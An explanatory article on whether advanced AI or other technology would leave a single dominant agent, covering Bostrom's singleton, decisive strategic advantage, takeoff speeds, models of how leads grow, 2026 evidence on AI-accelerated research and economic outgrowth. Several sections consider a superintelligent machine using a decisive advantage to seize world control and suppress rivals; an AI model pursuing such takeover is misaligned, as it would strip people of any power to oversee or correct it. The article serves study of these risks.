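# Will a technological transition leave a single dominant agent? The case for humans and for aliens

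## What a single dominant agent is and how one could arise

About two hundred states share political power on Earth, and no authority above them can overrule the strongest. Philosophers, economists and AI researchers disagree about whether that arrangement would survive much more powerful technology, especially machines that can improve themselves. One agent, whether a state, a company or a machine, might end up in charge of the whole civilization, or many might go on competing, trading and bargaining for as long as the civilization lasts. Any other species that develops technology, if there are any, would face the same two possibilities.

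### Singletons and multipolar outcomes

Rule by one agent is usually called a singleton, a term the philosopher Nick Bostrom took from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines it as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the highest level. That agency can prevent any threat to its own existence and supremacy, from inside or outside, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. An empire that taxes everybody but cannot stop the next revolt is not a singleton, nor is a state that nobody dares attack but whose orders stop at its border. The opposite of a singleton is a multipolar outcome, a lasting situation in which several independent agents hold power and none can overrule the others.

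Bostrom defined a single dominant agent broadly. It could be a democratic world republic or a world dictatorship. It could also be a superintelligent machine (one far beyond human ability in nearly every intellectual task), provided that no other entity could endanger it or thwart its plans, or a human mind copied into a computer and enhanced until it dominated the world. The agent need not be an organization. If all sufficiently advanced individuals or cultures came to hold the same basic values, Bostrom would count those values, together with everyone who held them, as one agent.

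Bostrom also described how a shared moral code could have the same effect. Suppose a code requires its followers to favour one another over outsiders. While the followers are few, outsiders lose little by staying out. Once enough agents follow the code and can detect and punish cheating, joining benefits even those who don't care about its content, and eventually everyone joins. Whether the result is a singleton depends on how much the code prescribes. A code detailed enough to direct a whole society toward common goals would make that society a single agent in Bostrom's broad sense, but a rule against theft alone would leave people's aims as divided as before.

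In each of these cases, the singleton can solve global coordination problems, such as stopping an arms race that every party would rather avoid. A singleton could be as varied internally as a liberal democracy, and a machine singleton might enforce a few background conditions so discreetly that its subjects hardly noticed. Other powerful minds can exist alongside a singleton, provided it can limit how powerful they become.

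Whether an agent is a singleton depends on where other agents are. A world government on Earth would not count as one if independent space colonies or alien civilizations were within its reach. A civilization could therefore lose its singleton by letting colonists leave. The universe could also hold many singletons, each too far from the others to influence them. *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* (Tomasik, 2011) reports Caspar Oesterheld's suggestion that a machine ruling the Earth might still face competition from extraterrestrials, and so hurry to build stronger successors whose goals it could not fully check.

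The answer matters because a singleton could restrain evolutionary competition, deciding which kinds of agent multiply, and a crowd of rivals could not.

### Decisive strategic advantage

The most discussed way a singleton could arise is through a large technological lead. Bostrom calls a large enough lead a decisive strategic advantage. *Superintelligence 7* (KatjaGrace, 2014), a reading guide to a chapter of his book *Superintelligence*, defines this as a level of technological and other superiority sufficient for complete world domination. How much superiority that takes depends on the era. *Decisive strategic advantage*, an entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, notes that a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today.

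An agent can have such an advantage and never use it. The United States was the only country with atomic bombs for four years after 1945. In the discussion under KatjaGrace's guide, one reader, JoshuaFox, proposed that it could have dominated the world by attacking Soviet cities at once. Another, Lumifer, doubted this because the Soviet Union had already recovered from losing much of its territory, army and industry in 1941 and 1942, and losing a few more cities would hardly have crippled it. Whichever of them is right, the American government did not try. A third reader, Larks, suggested this was because of risk aversion. A government facing an even chance of hegemony or destruction would probably decline the gamble, while a machine that was not risk-averse might accept it. Bostrom's chapter likewise concludes that a superintelligence would be more likely than a human group to use a decisive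 advantage to form a singleton.

Capability alone does not give one agent an advantage over the others. AI systems might together outperform all of humanity without anyone being able to dominate the others, if different owners controlled different copies. KatjaGrace remarks that new technologies usually turn out this way.

### Intelligence explosion and takeoff speed

The reason to expect a decisive lead from AI in particular goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better one, which could design a better one still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good called this an "intelligence explosion" and concluded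 that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. Later writers often drop that proviso, but Connolly, Althaus and Skipper restore it in *Good Machine, Nice Machine, Superintelligent*. Good also thought, wrongly, that somebody would probably build such a machine within the twentieth century.

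The term "intelligence explosion" now covers any period in which AI systems speed up the making of better AI systems, so that capability rises very fast. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* uses it for change much faster than human institutions can handle through their usual long deliberation and slow trial and error.

Good thought the explosion would follow "unquestionably", but his argument doesn't rule out that each improvement a machine makes to its design could be smaller or harder than the one before. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, therefore framed the question as one of returns on investment, meaning how much more intelligence a machine gains by using its present intelligence to improve itself. He borrowed a number from nuclear physics to illustrate this, the multiplication factor *k*, which is the average number of new neutrons that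 each neutron in a pile of uranium produces. The reaction dies away when *k* is below one and grows when *k* is above one. In the first pile to sustain a chain reaction, at Chicago in December 1942, *k* was 1.0006, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. The doubling took that long only because a small share of the neutrons were released late. If the immediate neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

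By analogy, if each further gain in intelligence takes exponentially more effort, self-improvement peters out. If returns are a little above break-even, AI speeds up the world economy without any one system outpacing it, a picture Yudkowsky associates with the economist Robin Hanson. If returns are well above break-even, and the machine can achieve them quickly by rewriting its software or acquiring more hardware, an intelligence explosion follows. Yudkowsky offers the uranium analogy as an illustration, not as evidence. None of this settles how many agents result, because a whole population of machines with many different owners could go through the explosion together.

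Takeoff speed is how quickly AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it. Bostrom distinguishes fast takeoffs, which take minutes, hours or days, from moderate ones that take months or years and slow ones that take decades or centuries. The AI researcher Paul Christiano defines speed by economic growth. He calls a takeoff fast if world output doubles within one year without first having doubled over a four-year period. People misunderstand each other because these scales differ. A transition that Christiano calls slow might take only a few years, which Bostrom would call moderate. Speed affects the number of agents because a project with a six-month lead would finish a three-week takeoff before its rivals began, while the same lead would matter little in a takeoff that lasted thirty years.

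### Three routes to one agent

A singleton could arise in three ways. One leader could get far ahead of everyone else during a fast transition and take control. Polities could merge over centuries, by conquest or federation, until one remained. Or agents could set up a common authority by agreement, or come to share goals so fully that they acted as a single agent without such an authority.

Most of the argument about AI concerns the leader who pulls away. That agent becomes a singleton only if four things happen, and the chance of all four is a product:

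P(takeover by a leader) = P(fast, concentrated transition) × P(the lead lasts, given that) × P(the lead becomes control, given that) × P(the agent keeps control, given that)

For a single agent to become dominant, the transition has to be concentrated as well as fast, since a boom that advances every laboratory and country at the same rate produces no leader. The lead then has to survive diffusion, the spread of a technology to others through trade, copying, hiring, leaks or theft. Next, the leader has to turn its superior machines into power over people who have armies and police, and who may regulate it or confiscate its gains first. Finally, it has to keep that power against outsiders who are catching up and against its own subordinates. KatjaGrace lists AI solutions to the problem of loyalty among the things that could make a leader's position stronger than that of any earlier leader.

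Each factor after the first is the probability of that step given that the earlier steps have happened. A lead is more likely to survive a transition of weeks than one of decades, so using the rate at which technological leads survive in general will make the product too small. It is just as easy to overestimate the product by finding each step plausible and not multiplying, since four steps at 80% each have only a 41% chance of all happening.

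Nor is the product the chance of a singleton. If no leader takes over, polities may still merge and agents may still agree, so the other routes add to the total:

P(singleton) = P(takeover by a leader) + P(no such takeover) × P(merger, agreement or shared goals, given no such takeover)

Someone could give takeover a one-in-twenty chance and still expect a singleton to arise eventually by another route. In practice the routes overlap, since a leader might use its advantage to extract a treaty rather than a surrender. Adding their probabilities therefore gives the right total only if each case is counted under a single route.

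### Published judgments

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life originating on Earth will eventually form a singleton. Social organization has grown from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies, and he expects this trend to end in a single agency. He also argues that better surveillance, lie detection and communication would make central control easier, though he grants that cryptography might make it harder. A breakthrough in AI or in molecular nanotechnology (machinery that builds things molecule by molecule) could give one agency a decisive lead, which it could use to stop others from catching up. Support for a common authority could also grow if problems that need one become more pressing, or after a catastrophe, as when the League of Nations and the United Nations were founded after the world wars.

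He adds that a singleton, once formed, might be perpetually stable, which supports his conclusion more than he makes explicit. "Eventually" sets no deadline, so if a civilization can enter a condition but not leave it, even a small chance of entering it each century adds up over enough centuries. Without that stability, "eventually" would be a much weaker claim, since a singleton that formed and then fell apart would satisfy it.

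Tomasik follows Bostrom in treating a singleton as the only protection against a future that belongs to whatever competes best, and thinks human values would prevail only if one forms. He is less sure that one will form. In a separate essay, he wrote that the chance might be above 25% if humans survive, which he considered high enough for the character of the civilization that forms it to matter a great deal.

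On Metaculus' *Will transformative AI result in a singleton* (2023), a question on a public forecasting site, 54 people gave a joint forecast of 50%, with a range from 17% to 74%. This suggests they know little about the answer, and the site will not settle the question until 2050. Forecasters gave a lower figure for a narrower question, in a series to which will_aldred (2024) contributed about the five years after the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities). In late 2025, they put the chance that a single AI company would dominate the world economy in that period at 6%. The two figures are compatible because a singleton could be a government or a machine rather than a company, and could arrive much later than five years on.

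The best-known doubts also concern takeover by one small project, which is narrower than Bostrom's hypothesis. Hanson, who spent nine years as an AI researcher before turning to economics, sees his long dispute with Yudkowsky as being about whether a single architectural idea can transform what a system can do. "I never saw an architecture choice make a huge difference", he writes in a passage quoted by KatjaGrace, at least relative to other reasonable choices. In his experience, a big system is good mostly because its builders got a great many details right. If intelligence is like that, a lone project would have to find thousands of improvements faster than everybody else combined, and no single discovery would be enough for it to take over.

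In a guest contribution to the same guide, Christiano argues that new technologies normally spread. A small group with a better technique still does research more slowly than the rest of the world, unless the technique is good enough to outweigh the group's size. The group usually does best by selling or leasing its technology, which is worth more the more widely people use it. War changes this only partly, because allies share technology. Anyone who expects AI to give one group a decisive advantage therefore needs to explain why AI is unusual. Christiano estimates that a team with a billion-dollar budget would need something like a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete everyone else, which he considers conceivable but unlikely. A project that already spends a hundred billion dollars would need only a hundredfold jump, so his argument is much stronger against a start-up gaining a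 decisive advantage than against a giant company or a state doing so.

He does not rule the jump out. In the discussion he agreed with Bostrom that a very fast change in capability would probably bring a decisive advantage, especially if it took most of the world by surprise. If AI research suddenly became the resource that mattered most, he suggested, a company with 0.01% of the world's resources might find itself holding 90%. Scott Alexander's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* reports that Christiano, the leading gradualist in that debate, still gives a fast takeoff about one chance in three. That estimate covers only the speed of the transition, not whether the leader's advantage would last or could be turned into rule.

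In *AI Monotheism vs AI Polytheism*, the AI researcher Beren Millidge (2026) observes that theorists have mostly assumed a single winner, but he considers a lasting balance among several competing and cooperating AI systems more probable. He thinks the outcome depends on whether attack or defence has the advantage in cyberwarfare, how well information operations work, and the physical limits on how far a machine can keep improving itself.

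## How the speed of the transition sets the size of the lead

A lead is a length of time, but what a leader can do to its rivals depends on how much more capable it is at a given moment. The speed of progress turns one into the other. Suppose two competitors follow the same path of improvement, one of them L months behind the other, and capability on that path doubles every D months. The leader is then ahead by a factor of

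capability gap = 2^(L/D)

A six-month lead makes the leader 1.4 times as capable as its rival if capability doubles every year, and 64 times as capable if it doubles every month. Halving the doubling time squares this ratio. *Most Technologies Aren't Races* gives an extreme example, in which China is six months ahead of the United States one night and has fusion power and starships the next morning, but doubts that this could happen while computing power is the scarce resource.

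The factor means little unless we know what has doubled. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026), a paper from the research group Forethought, illustrates this with chess. Chess programs have gained roughly the same number of points each year on the Elo scale, which ranks players by results, so their progress looks linear. But an Elo score is the logarithm of a player's strength, and a program's odds of beating a fixed opponent have grown exponentially over the same years. A sixty-four-fold lead is therefore clear if it means sixty-four times as many equally good researchers, but not if it means being sixty-four times as intelligent.

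The formula also holds L fixed while D shrinks, but people who agree about speed can still disagree about how much the lead would shrink. If machines accelerated everything equally, including a rival's efforts to catch up, a one-year lead would shrink to a month or two and the capability gap would stay the same. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Soft takeoff can still lead to decisive strategic advantage*, argued that the lead would shrink much less than that, because leaks, spying and investors' patience would still depend on human timescales. He accepted for the sake of argument Christiano's expectation of something like the Industrial Revolution, only 10 to 100 times faster. A lead of 0.3 to 3 years would then be equivalent to a 30-year lead in the industrial era, and Kokotajlo thinks a great power 30 years ahead of everyone else could have conquered the world. He put the chance that a single project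 would gain that kind of advantage at 30% or more. As he says, this is an argument from analogy, and no industrial power ever got 30 years ahead of all the others.

### Where a lead comes from

Nobody has to be better than the rest for a lead to appear, since chance alone will produce one. Suppose n projects work independently, and each reaches some threshold, say a machine that can do AI research unaided, at a random date within a window of W years. The n dates cut the window into n + 1 stretches that are equally long on average, so

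expected lead of first over second = W/(n + 1)

With a ten-year window and four projects, the winner leads by two years on average. With nineteen projects, it leads by six months. A crowded field shortens the lead, but faster progress can easily outweigh this. With four projects and yearly doubling, the winner is typically ahead by a factor of 4, while with nineteen projects and monthly doubling it is ahead by a factor of 64. The lead also varies a good deal by chance. With nineteen projects, it exceeds a year about one time in seven and falls short of a month about as often.

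Real projects hire from the same pool of people, read the same papers, buy the same chips and copy one another, so their arrival dates are not independent. They bunch together, which shortens the lead. The model also leaves out factors that lengthen the lead. Arrival dates that cluster around the middle of the window, with a few early outliers, give the first project a longer average lead than dates spread evenly. A project that pulls ahead also attracts money and staff.

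Bostrom's estimates of historical lags provide a rough check. In *Superintelligence*, he took six technologies that the United States and the Soviet Union both considered strategically important, and estimated how long the second country took to match the first. The two right-hand columns below use the gap formula to show what lags of that length would mean for AI systems at two rates of progress.

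| Technology | Lag of second country | AI gap, doubling yearly | AI gap, doubling every 4 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fission bomb | 49 months | 17 | 4,900 |
| Fusion bomb | 36 months | 8 | 510 |
| Satellite launch | 4 months | 1.3 | 2 |
| Human spaceflight | 1 month | 1.1 | 1.2 |
| Intercontinental missile | 4 months | 1.3 | 2 |
| Missile with several independently aimed warheads | 60 months | 32 | 33,000 |

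Bostrom concluded that such projects typically have lags of a few months to a few years, longer than a fast takeoff but shorter than a slow one. However, he had only six cases, all from one rivalry between two states with enormous budgets. The machines also needed factories, which software does not. Bostrom thought mathematical discoveries might be a closer match for AI, and a lead in mathematics can go unnoticed. British government cryptographers knew the two central ideas of public-key cryptography in the early 1970s, some years before academics found and published them in 1976 and 1978.

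A constant D is the simplest case. If progress accelerates, a modest lead can grow large partway through the transition. Bostrom imagines a takeoff that lasts a year, with a second project six months behind. The leader takes nine months to reach what he calls the crossover, after which most of the system's improvement comes from the system itself, and only three more months to reach superintelligence. Although the two takeoffs overlap by six months, the leader reaches superintelligence three months before its rival reaches the crossover.

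### Whether the feedback fades or accelerates

How short D could become depends on what happens when AI systems do AI research. Forethought estimated in 2025 that the number of AI systems companies could run at a given level of ability was growing about 25-fold a year, with efficiency gains contributing a factor of 10 and additional hardware a factor of 2.5. At that rate, the number grows fivefold in six months, so a company six months behind could run a fifth as many machine researchers as the leader. Forethought expected that such growth, if it continued until machines matched the world's human researchers, would produce a century of technological progress within a decade. At ten times the old pace, a six-month lead would equal five years of progress at the old pace.

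More researchers do not guarantee faster progress, because discoveries get harder as the easy ones run out. In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson asked whether better software alone could keep progress accelerating despite this difficulty once machines did all the research. They held the stock of computer hardware constant.

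Their toy version starts with one machine researcher that writes one paper a month. Two papers double the software's efficiency, so the same hardware can then run two researchers. If each doubling takes three times as many papers as the last, successive doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If each takes only 1.5 times as many, they take 2 months, 1.5 months, a little over 1 month and so on, and in theory infinitely many doublings fit into eight months. If each takes exactly twice as many, the growing workforce cancels the growing difficulty, so every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential.

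The balance is measured by r, the number of times software doubles for each doubling of all the research effort ever spent on it. Each doubling takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long as the one before, so growth slows when r is below 1, stays exponential at 1 and accelerates above it. Suppose the first doubling takes a month. With r at 3, the next three take 19 days, 12 days and less than 8 days. With r at 0.7, each takes 35% longer than the last, but software still becomes about 30 times better in a little under a year. Slowing growth can therefore produce a large gap too. A rival that started six months later and improved in the same way would be behind by a factor of more than ten at that point, though the gap would then shrink as the leader slowed down.

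Eth and Davidson estimated r from past research by humans. They cite an analysis by the research group Epoch AI, which estimated r at 1.4 for image recognition, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. Epoch's central figures for other kinds of software run from 0.8 for computer chess to 3.5 for programs that solve logic problems. Most of these figures cover only efficiency. Eth and Davidson arrived at a range of roughly 1 to 4 after allowing for new abilities and for gains from adjusting a model after its main training.

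But those gains came while hardware was growing quickly, which may explain some of them. Researchers need chips to run the experiments that test their ideas. Each increase in computing power may also have opened up new easy discoveries that would not exist on a fixed stock of machines. Eth and Davidson therefore lowered their estimate for constant hardware to between 0.5 and 2, which leaves the threshold of 1 well inside the range.

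*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) describes the debate over this question as heated. The disagreement is about whether thought can substitute for experiment. If it can, a million machine researchers will pick better experiments, catch bugs before a run begins and stop each run once the answer is clear. If every discovery needs its own large experiment, they will have to wait for the same chips. Eth and Davidson lean toward the first view, noting that OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of its computing power, which suggests that small experiments can substitute for large ones. That is decent evidence that small experiments can help improve a known design, but weaker evidence that they can help find a new one, whose advantage might show only at full size.

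Training time is a second limit, because a leading model can take months to train and cannot help with research until it is ready. Eth and Davidson answer that developers can use part of any efficiency gain to shorten training. After a 30-fold gain, for example, a company could train a model ten times larger in a third of the time. They think training time would delay an intelligence explosion but not prevent it, and they judge such an explosion "at least decently likely".

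A follow-up, *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025), gives a probability of about 60% that such an explosion would compress more than three years of AI progress into less than one. According to the paper's summary on the Alignment Forum, the chance of compressing more than ten years is about 20%. In the more likely case, a six-month lead would be equivalent to at least eighteen months at the earlier pace. That is a serious advantage, but well short of the overnight transformation in the fusion-and-starships example.

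### Generation time

Many mathematical models of self-improvement make the rate of progress proportional to capability raised to some power. If that power is above 1, capability reaches infinity at a definite date, which mathematicians call a singularity. Few people take the infinity literally, but the curve suggests that a small lead in time near that date would be an enormous lead in capability. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* argues that the infinity comes largely from treating improvement as continuous.

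In practice, improvement goes in rounds. A system helps to design its successor, which developers must train and test before it can start work on the next. The paper calls the length of one round the generation time. If the generation time is fixed, only finitely many rounds fit before any given date, and each adds a finite amount, so capability cannot become infinite however large the steps are. A singularity requires the rounds to shrink quickly enough that infinitely many fit into a finite period. If the rounds take 1, 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 of a year and so on, all are over within two years. If they take 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 of a year and so on, the total time grows without limit and no singularity occurs, even if each round multiplies capability by a huge number.

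A round that rewrites the software surrounding a model might take seconds, but one that redesigns the main training takes months, and one that replaces the machines that etch the most advanced chips could take decades. The paper considers it very unlikely that anybody could bring the length of all the important rounds close to zero. Even without a singularity, growth can be faster than exponential, and the paper concludes that this is the default for a self-improvement loop with increasing returns.

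Its example is a measure that grows by 10% in one month, 20% in the next and 30% in the one after. If this pattern continues, the measure follows the curve e^(0.05t²), with t in months, which doesn't become infinite at any finite time. That would hardly matter to a competitor. A rival six months behind on that curve trails by a factor of 6 at month six and about 220 at month twelve, though it is still six months behind. The argument about singularities therefore does less to settle whether there will be a single winner than it might seem to. The importance of a lead depends on how many rounds fit into it. A six-month lead is two rounds when each takes three months, and 26 when each takes a week.

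The paper also sketches how an explosion might unfold. Progress is exponential at a human pace in the first phase, then speeds up in the second as machines take over the research and shorten the rounds. In the third phase, the rounds cannot get any shorter, and growth is exponential again but much faster. Finally, it levels off near some ceiling. A fixed lead in time would give a widening gap during the second phase and a large, steady one during the third. In the last phase, the leader stalls and the followers climb toward the same ceiling. The leader's greatest advantage would therefore be temporary, unless it had used that time to stop the others or the ceiling depended on resources it had already taken.

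### One project or a whole economy

The discussion so far has assumed that each competitor advances independently. In a long exchange of blog posts in 2008, Hanson and Yudkowsky argued about whether an intelligence explosion could be so self-contained. Yudkowsky expected a local explosion, in which one project's machine would find ways to improve its own design and the gains would stay within that machine. Hanson expected the whole economy to accelerate together.

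Hanson was predicting fast change. Bostrom reports his estimates that the world economy doubled every 224,000 years when people were hunter-gatherers, every 909 years under farming and every 6.3 years in the industrial era. Another jump of the same magnitude would bring the doubling time down to about two weeks. By the gap formula, a six-month lead would then be worth a factor of about 8,000. But the formula assumes that the follower has to repeat the leader's progress unaided, while in Hanson's picture everyone has help. A company that grows by buying tools, parts and ideas also speeds up the growth of its suppliers, which sell to its competitors too. The two men disagreed less about D than about whether the improving agent would depend on outsiders.

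In her reading guide, KatjaGrace asked why intelligence should grow explosively when wealth grows steadily, even though people who invest get more money to invest. One reader, diegocaleiro, compared a superintelligence to a large island with a great deal of internal trade hidden from the outside economy. Yudkowsky's argument depends on this comparison being accurate. Hanson's experience that large systems owe their quality to many details counts against it, since an island would have to supply all those details itself. KatjaGrace added that before the crossover, most of a project's improvement comes from the rest of the world, which suggests that the rest of the world is then improving about as fast.

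Christiano developed a position between theirs in a 2018 essay on takeoff speeds. He agreed that AI would eventually transform the world in the space of a few years, but expected its capability to rise continuously. He argued that before anyone built a machine that was superb at AI research, someone would have built a slightly worse one that was already very valuable. Companies would invest in it and use it, and the economic effects would be visible well before anything uncontrollable appeared. Yudkowsky replied that regulators could keep products such as self-driving cars off the road for years, so the economy might change little before the critical machines arrived.

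If progress is continuous, a small group is unlikely to jump from obscurity to dominance through one discovery, but progress can still be very fast. With a doubling time of one month, for example, a six-month lead amounts to a factor of 64. Kokotajlo's argument starts from this point. I. J. Good's original chain of ever better machines is also compatible with small steps, provided they come quickly.

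### Evidence from late 2026

By 2026 AI systems were doing a sizeable share of AI research, so there is now some evidence against which to check these arguments. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that the company's engineers ship on average eight times as much code per quarter as they did from 2021 to 2025. It also says that no system can yet design and develop its own successor without people. Code is only one input to research, so eight times the code may not mean anything close to eight times the progress.

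The most detailed measurement is *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. According to Lorica's *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks reviewing performance data on released and unreleased models, computing and staffing records, and employee surveys, and interviewed about fifteen employees. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) gives the comparison period as March 2024 to October 2025 and the plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times the earlier pace. The METR team was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the change, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI.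 It found no bottleneck that would clearly prevent further acceleration.

The doubling is uncertain. Lorica notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and drops to 1.4 when the analysis includes models from other companies. METR discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the team had found most informative, saying it could help other developers, so outsiders cannot check the central judgment. METR's companion *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that its mid-July models posed a low risk of catastrophe, but considers it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold for automated research.

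Google DeepMind has also credited AI with speeding up its work. In an interview on 29 November, its chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, called recursive self-improvement a major factor in its growing capabilities (*Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, The News International, 2026). The article uses that phrase for AI that helps scientists design, train and debug its successors, which is much less than AI doing that work alone. His remark is an executive's opinion of his own laboratory, so it is weaker evidence than METR's estimate.

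Measurements across companies also show acceleration, but not all of it came from automated research. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* found a speed-up on three of four measures. Two separate trends fitted those three best, with reasoning models (which work through a problem at length before answering) improving two to three times as fast as other models. Several changes arrived within the same few months, including more computing power spent on each answer and heavier use of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding success. This fits neither side of the old debate well. New methods did change the trend, contrary to what Hanson's experience would suggest, but there were several of them, and no single machine invented them for itself. METR likewise thinks factors other than AI assistance probably mattered more in late 2025.

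These studies also allow a rough estimate of D. One popular measure is the length of the tasks a model can reliably complete, based on how long they take a person. *METR Time Horizons* calculates that this length doubled about every 3.5 months among models released in 2024 and 2025, and two forecasters at the AI Futures Project put the doubling time in 2026 at 4 and 4.5 months. At those rates, a developer with a six-month lead would have a model that can complete tasks 2.5 to 3.3 times as long as its rival's can. If AI assistance halved a doubling time of 3.5 months and the lead stayed at six months, the tasks would be about 11 times as long. These tasks are mostly coding, and a system that handles tasks three times as long is not three times as powerful in any general sense. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) adds that the abilities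 most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure as they grow.

A doubled pace is much less than an intelligence explosion, and it does not show that one has begun. It would be compatible with an r of 0.7, where growth speeds up once as machines join the work and then fades. To tell the cases apart, researchers would need to see each doubling take less time than the last while hardware stayed roughly constant. Even that would be only partial evidence, because *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* shows that measurements over a limited period cannot establish how a feedback process will eventually behave. So far the record looks most like what Christiano expected, with a continuous rise across several large companies and no little-known project suddenly pulling ahead. It does not yet test Yudkowsky's claim, which is about machines that no longer need human researchers.

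The gap formula also assumes that both competitors follow the same path at the same speed, so it leaves out the simpler possibility that one is faster. If one company moved at twice the old pace while its closest rival kept to the old pace, its lead would grow each year by a year of old-pace progress, even without an explosion or a secret breakthrough. METR's assessment covered only one company, so it does not show whether this is happening.

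## Whether an economic lead grows or fades

Countries that grow at the same steady percentage rate keep the same relative sizes, whereas a company that improves faster than its rivals increases its lead. Output has doubled about every 30 years in recent history. If the American economy is eight times the size of the British one and both keep growing at that pace, it will still be eight times the size in a century.

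In Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), Tom Davidson asked what would happen to such ratios if AI made growth accelerate. If machines could do every kind of work, an economy could use its output to build more workers, who would produce more output, so growth would speed up as the economy got bigger. Davidson grants that most economists don't expect AI to raise growth much. If it did, the leading country might come to produce over 99% of the world's output without attacking anybody.

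### Why the larger economy pulls away

In the simplest version of the argument, countries neither trade nor copy one another, and each follows the equation

Y(t) = Y0/(1 − kY0t)

Here Y0 is the country's initial output, t is time, and k is a constant. The growth rate is always k times current output, so a country with twice the output grows at twice the percentage rate. Output becomes infinite when the denominator reaches zero, at time 1/(kY0), which comes sooner for a larger country. If one country starts with twice the output of another, it has three times as much when it is halfway to its own date, 11 times as much at 90% of the way, and 101 times as much at 99%.

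No real economy would reach infinite output, but the argument doesn't need it to. As with AI projects that follow the same path, a constant lead in years becomes a larger gap as growth speeds up. In Davidson's example, a country whose economy is 50% larger than its rival's is 14 years ahead at today's growth rate of about 3%. If it were still 14 years ahead when output was doubling every two years, it would be seven doublings ahead, or 128 times as large. But the lead in years might shrink during the acceleration.

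### Trade, supply chains and copying

When countries trade freely, growth in one feeds growth in the others, and larger trading blocs grow faster. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other three-quarters would outgrow it if they traded among themselves without it. A country therefore needs more than half of world output to outgrow everybody else combined. Above that threshold, it could do so even without trading, which would strengthen its position in bargaining over the terms on which it trades.

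Davidson thinks AI could lift the leader past the threshold, and cites Britain, whose share of world output rose eightfold, from 1% to 8%, between 1500 and 1900. American output is now about a third of the rest of the world's. If that ratio rose eightfold, the United States would produce about 70% of world output, and the same rise would give China two-thirds. But Britain is a weak precedent. Its rise took four centuries, and even as the first industrial country, with the world's largest empire, it still produced less than a tenth of world output. Britain also had more room to grow by selling abroad, because the rest of the world's economy was a hundred times the size of its own when its rise began. For the United States, the rest of the world is only three times as large.

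A bloc would start closer to the threshold than a single country. Davidson counts the United States and its allies as already above half, but only just. His figures are 25% for the United States, 15% for the European Union, 4% for Japan, 3% for Britain, 2% for Canada and 1.5% for Australia, which add up to 50.5%. Without Australia, the bloc would have 49%.

The equation also treats output as a single good, but growth needs thousands of different goods, and no country makes them all. Advanced chips depend on machines from one Dutch company, ASML, and a country that cut itself off would have to rediscover what ASML knows. Davidson imagines that a sudden break might cut output everywhere to a third of its previous level, which would leave the leader's share unchanged. The leader could also recover quickly. An economy that doubles every year makes up a threefold loss in about 19 months, and one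 that doubles every week does so in 11 days. So Davidson isn't persuaded by the objection, and he thinks a gradual separation, in which the leader's output never falls, is more likely than a sudden one.

His example assumes that both sides lose equally, which is not guaranteed. If a leader with 60% of world output lost two-thirds of its output while the rest of the world lost half, the two would end up level.

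Davidson considers diffusion a much more serious objection. The leader has to discover each new technology, and followers can copy it. Copying let Japan and later China grow much faster than the United States during the twentieth century. In AI, the Chinese company DeepSeek built its R1 model by copying and improving on American training methods. OpenAI's announcement of its o1 model helped anyone trying to reproduce it, partly by including a graph showing that the model did better with more computing per answer. When a company sells access to a model, customers can collect its answers and train their own models on them. Followers can also take apart robots and phones to learn how they work.

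A government could try to block this, but it would have to forbid sales that make its own companies richer. Each sale benefits the seller and the foreign buyer, but it also teaches the buyer's country something about how to make the product, which the seller has no reason to take into account. Davidson also expects much of the new economy to grow up outside the leading country. Machine labour is worth most when combined with factories, raw materials and human manual labour, and most of those are abroad. American AI systems might direct workers in German factories to build better robots, which would then build the next generation there. American companies might still own the profits, but the German government could tax them.

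Another objection is that the winners would set a dangerous precedent. If 51 of 100 equal partners formed a bloc and left the other 49 behind, 26 of the 51 could then do the same to the remaining 25. People who foresaw this might refuse to join the first bloc. Davidson answers that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together, and that if the bloc is one country, its government could stop half of the economy from splitting off. He also suggests that AI might make promises binding, or that the members might accept the risk.

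He concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the rest of the world, but only if it made a large, well-coordinated effort to prevent diffusion, and he doesn't know whether any country would do so. He thinks the most likely candidates are an American-led bloc that extended its current controls on chip exports to outgrow authoritarian countries, or a small group that had seized power and could override everyone else's commercial interests. He adds that claiming resources in space could make such a lead permanent.

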